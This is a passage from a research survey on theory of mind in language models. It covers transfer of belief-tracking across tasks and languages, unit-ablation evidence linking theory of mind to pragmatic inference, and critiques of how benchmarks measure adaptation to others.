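Chan and colleagues also tested transfer directly by fine-tuning three small models on the moved-object stories, the negotiations or both, then testing them on the conversations. Accuracy on beliefs rose by roughly 10 to 50 percentage points, and models trained on both tasks generally did best. Training on conversations in one language tended to help in others. For example, a model trained in French did best in English.

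This is the most encouraging result on transfer between tasks, because a negotiation has little in common with a conversation that somebody leaves. But all three tasks use scored questions about beliefs, and the models started from low scores, so part of what they learned may be what kind of answer such questions require. Nguyen and Salim found that models were confused about the task when the questions concerned users' beliefs, which makes this a real possibility.

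### Characters' beliefs and speakers' meanings

*Pragmatic inference* means working out what a speaker means beyond the words, as when a friend near a closed window remarks on the heat. Inferring an author's beliefs is more like this than like the moved-object task, because in both cases the evidence is what somebody chose to say.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, examined whether models use the same components for pragmatic inference as for theory of mind. Across 48 models, those that did better on one tended to do better on the other (a correlation of 0.68). Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatic scores better than two tests of general language ability did. General capability could still explain the correlation, so the researchers also intervened on 20 of the models.

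They borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to locate brain regions:

1. **Contrast.** They wrote pairs of similar texts, only one of which requires reasoning about a mind. In one text, Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out for a run. In its counterpart, a printed bus schedule is out of date. Both contain outdated information, but a schedule doesn't believe anything.
2. **Locate.** They recorded the activity of every unit (a single number in a layer's output) just before the model answered. They selected the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of text, up to 1% of the total.
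3. **Remove.** They set those units to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. As a control, they removed the same number of units that responded least to the contrast.

The table shows their estimates, averaged over all the models and several sets of contrasting texts. The units come from their statistical model, so only the relative sizes matter. Where the interval includes zero, the data don't establish an effect.

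| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Loss on pragmatic inference | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Extra loss on theory of mind, compared with the control | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Extra loss on pragmatic inference, compared with the control | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Loss on general language ability | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Extra loss on pragmatic inference, compared with general language ability | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

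The located units contribute to both abilities, but removing them causes only slightly more loss than the control. The last row bears on whether the components are specific to reasoning about minds. If they are, removing them should damage pragmatic inference more than general language ability, but the experiment couldn't establish that. Tsvilodub and colleagues call the evidence for shared components suggestive.

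The texts about false beliefs and economic games accounted for most of the extra loss. The researchers located other units using texts about what a speaker intends, and were puzzled that these units did not have the predicted effect. If one mechanism served characters and speakers equally, the texts about speakers should have been a good way to find it.

Removing the belief units harmed *entity tracking* (following where things are and what happens to them) about as much as it harmed the other two abilities. So the shared component may keep track of people and objects without representing anyone's mind. The lookbacks that link Carla to her cup would be useful for all three abilities.

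Even a stronger result would not show that models track what an author knows and believes. The speakers in these tests are nearly always characters in short invented scenes. A model could use the same components to represent what Tom believes and what Tom means by a remark, but different ones to represent what the person who wrote about Tom believes.

### Working out a request from the situation

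Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested whether a model uses what a speaker knows to decide what the speaker means. They ran 200 simulated scenes in which one character says something ambiguous, and GPT-4o-mini chose the other character's next action from four options.

One character asks another, "Can you open the window?", but the window's handle is broken. If the speaker doesn't know about the handle, this is a request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open. If both know, and the listener knows that the speaker knows, the speaker is more likely asking whether the window can still be opened. The researchers varied who knew about the handle, and in some scenes they told the listener what the speaker knew.

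GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was low across all the versions. Stating what the speaker knew, so that the model didn't have to infer it, didn't clearly improve accuracy. This suggests the difficulty lay in using the information to interpret the remark, or in matching that interpretation to an action. Similarly, in SimpleToM, models correctly answered that Mary didn't know about the mould but often mispredicted what she would do.

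Lombardi and Lenci think earlier successes may reflect memorised patterns. Their evidence comes from one small model from 2024, and they don't report how people answer the same questions. Some of the intended answers are debatable, since a person who knows a window's handle is broken might still ask somebody to try the window.

### Answering questions about people and adapting to them

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) make a more general objection in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*. They argue that most of these tests don't directly measure whether a model adapts to others, which they call *functional* theory of mind. They distinguish this from *literal* theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do. For example, a model playing rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always plays rock has only the literal ability if it correctly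 predicts rock but keeps playing scissors.

Riemer and colleagues had models play simple games of this kind, in which a table gives each player's reward for every combination of moves. Models sometimes predicted well but adapted poorly, and sometimes did the reverse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a gap between knowing and doing, and treats it as a deeper criticism than the concern that test questions leaked.

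One reply is that a model may understand its partner and still make a poor move, because it can fail to work out the best response or to carry it out. SimpleToM gives this reply some support, because models predicted Mary's behaviour much better once the prompt reminded them of their own answer about what she knew. They had the information but weren't using it. But critics can accept this and still argue that testing only a model's answers tells us little about how it will treat people.

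The objection also applies differently to a base model, because continuing the text is its action. When it completes "David goes to get the wine from the", it has to choose the next word using whatever it has inferred about David's mind, without being asked about it. The same is true when it continues an unsigned letter. In these cases, questions about beliefs are a poor substitute for measuring the continuation itself, as the objection suggests, but a matrix game is no better a substitute.

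### What transfer would require

To show that one ability covers characters, authors and users, researchers would have to find the model components involved using one kind of text, then show that changing them has the expected effects on the other kinds. Good scores in all three settings wouldn't be enough, because a capable model could use a different mechanism for each.

Researchers could test whether a model uses the same mechanism to track the beliefs of characters, authors and users. For example, a character in a story might make the false claim that goldfish forget everything within seconds, an essayist might assume it in a piece about aquariums, and a user might ask how to keep such a forgetful pet entertained. Researchers could use stories alone to locate the model's representation of the belief, then alter it while the model continues the essay or predicts the user's next message.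 If the mechanism is shared, the model should stop writing the essay and the message as if goldfish had no memory. Its own statements about goldfish and its ability to follow who did what should stay the same.

The last condition matters because a shared component may not be specific to beliefs. The value slot that Steele, Wen and Han found held a colour whether it was Anna's belief or the truth, so it would appear in any comparison between characters and authors.

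These are the main combinations that researchers have tested:

| From | To | Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar stories | Altered or generated stories | Answers | Lower scores, with large differences between models |
| Moved objects and negotiations | Conversations | Fine-tuning | Clear gains in small models |
| One language | Another language | Fine-tuning | Gains in most cases |
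| Questions about a character's belief | Questions about the character's actions | Intervention | Small gains |
| A character's belief | A speaker's meaning | Removing units | Weak evidence of shared components |
| Another person's belief | The user's belief | Answers | Newer models much worse on the user's false beliefs |
| A character's belief | An author's belief | None found | Unknown |
| An author's belief | A user's belief | None found | Unknown |

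The interventions in this table all used English. The experiments on other languages measured only answers, so it is also unknown whether a model that gets David's belief right in English and French uses the same components for both.
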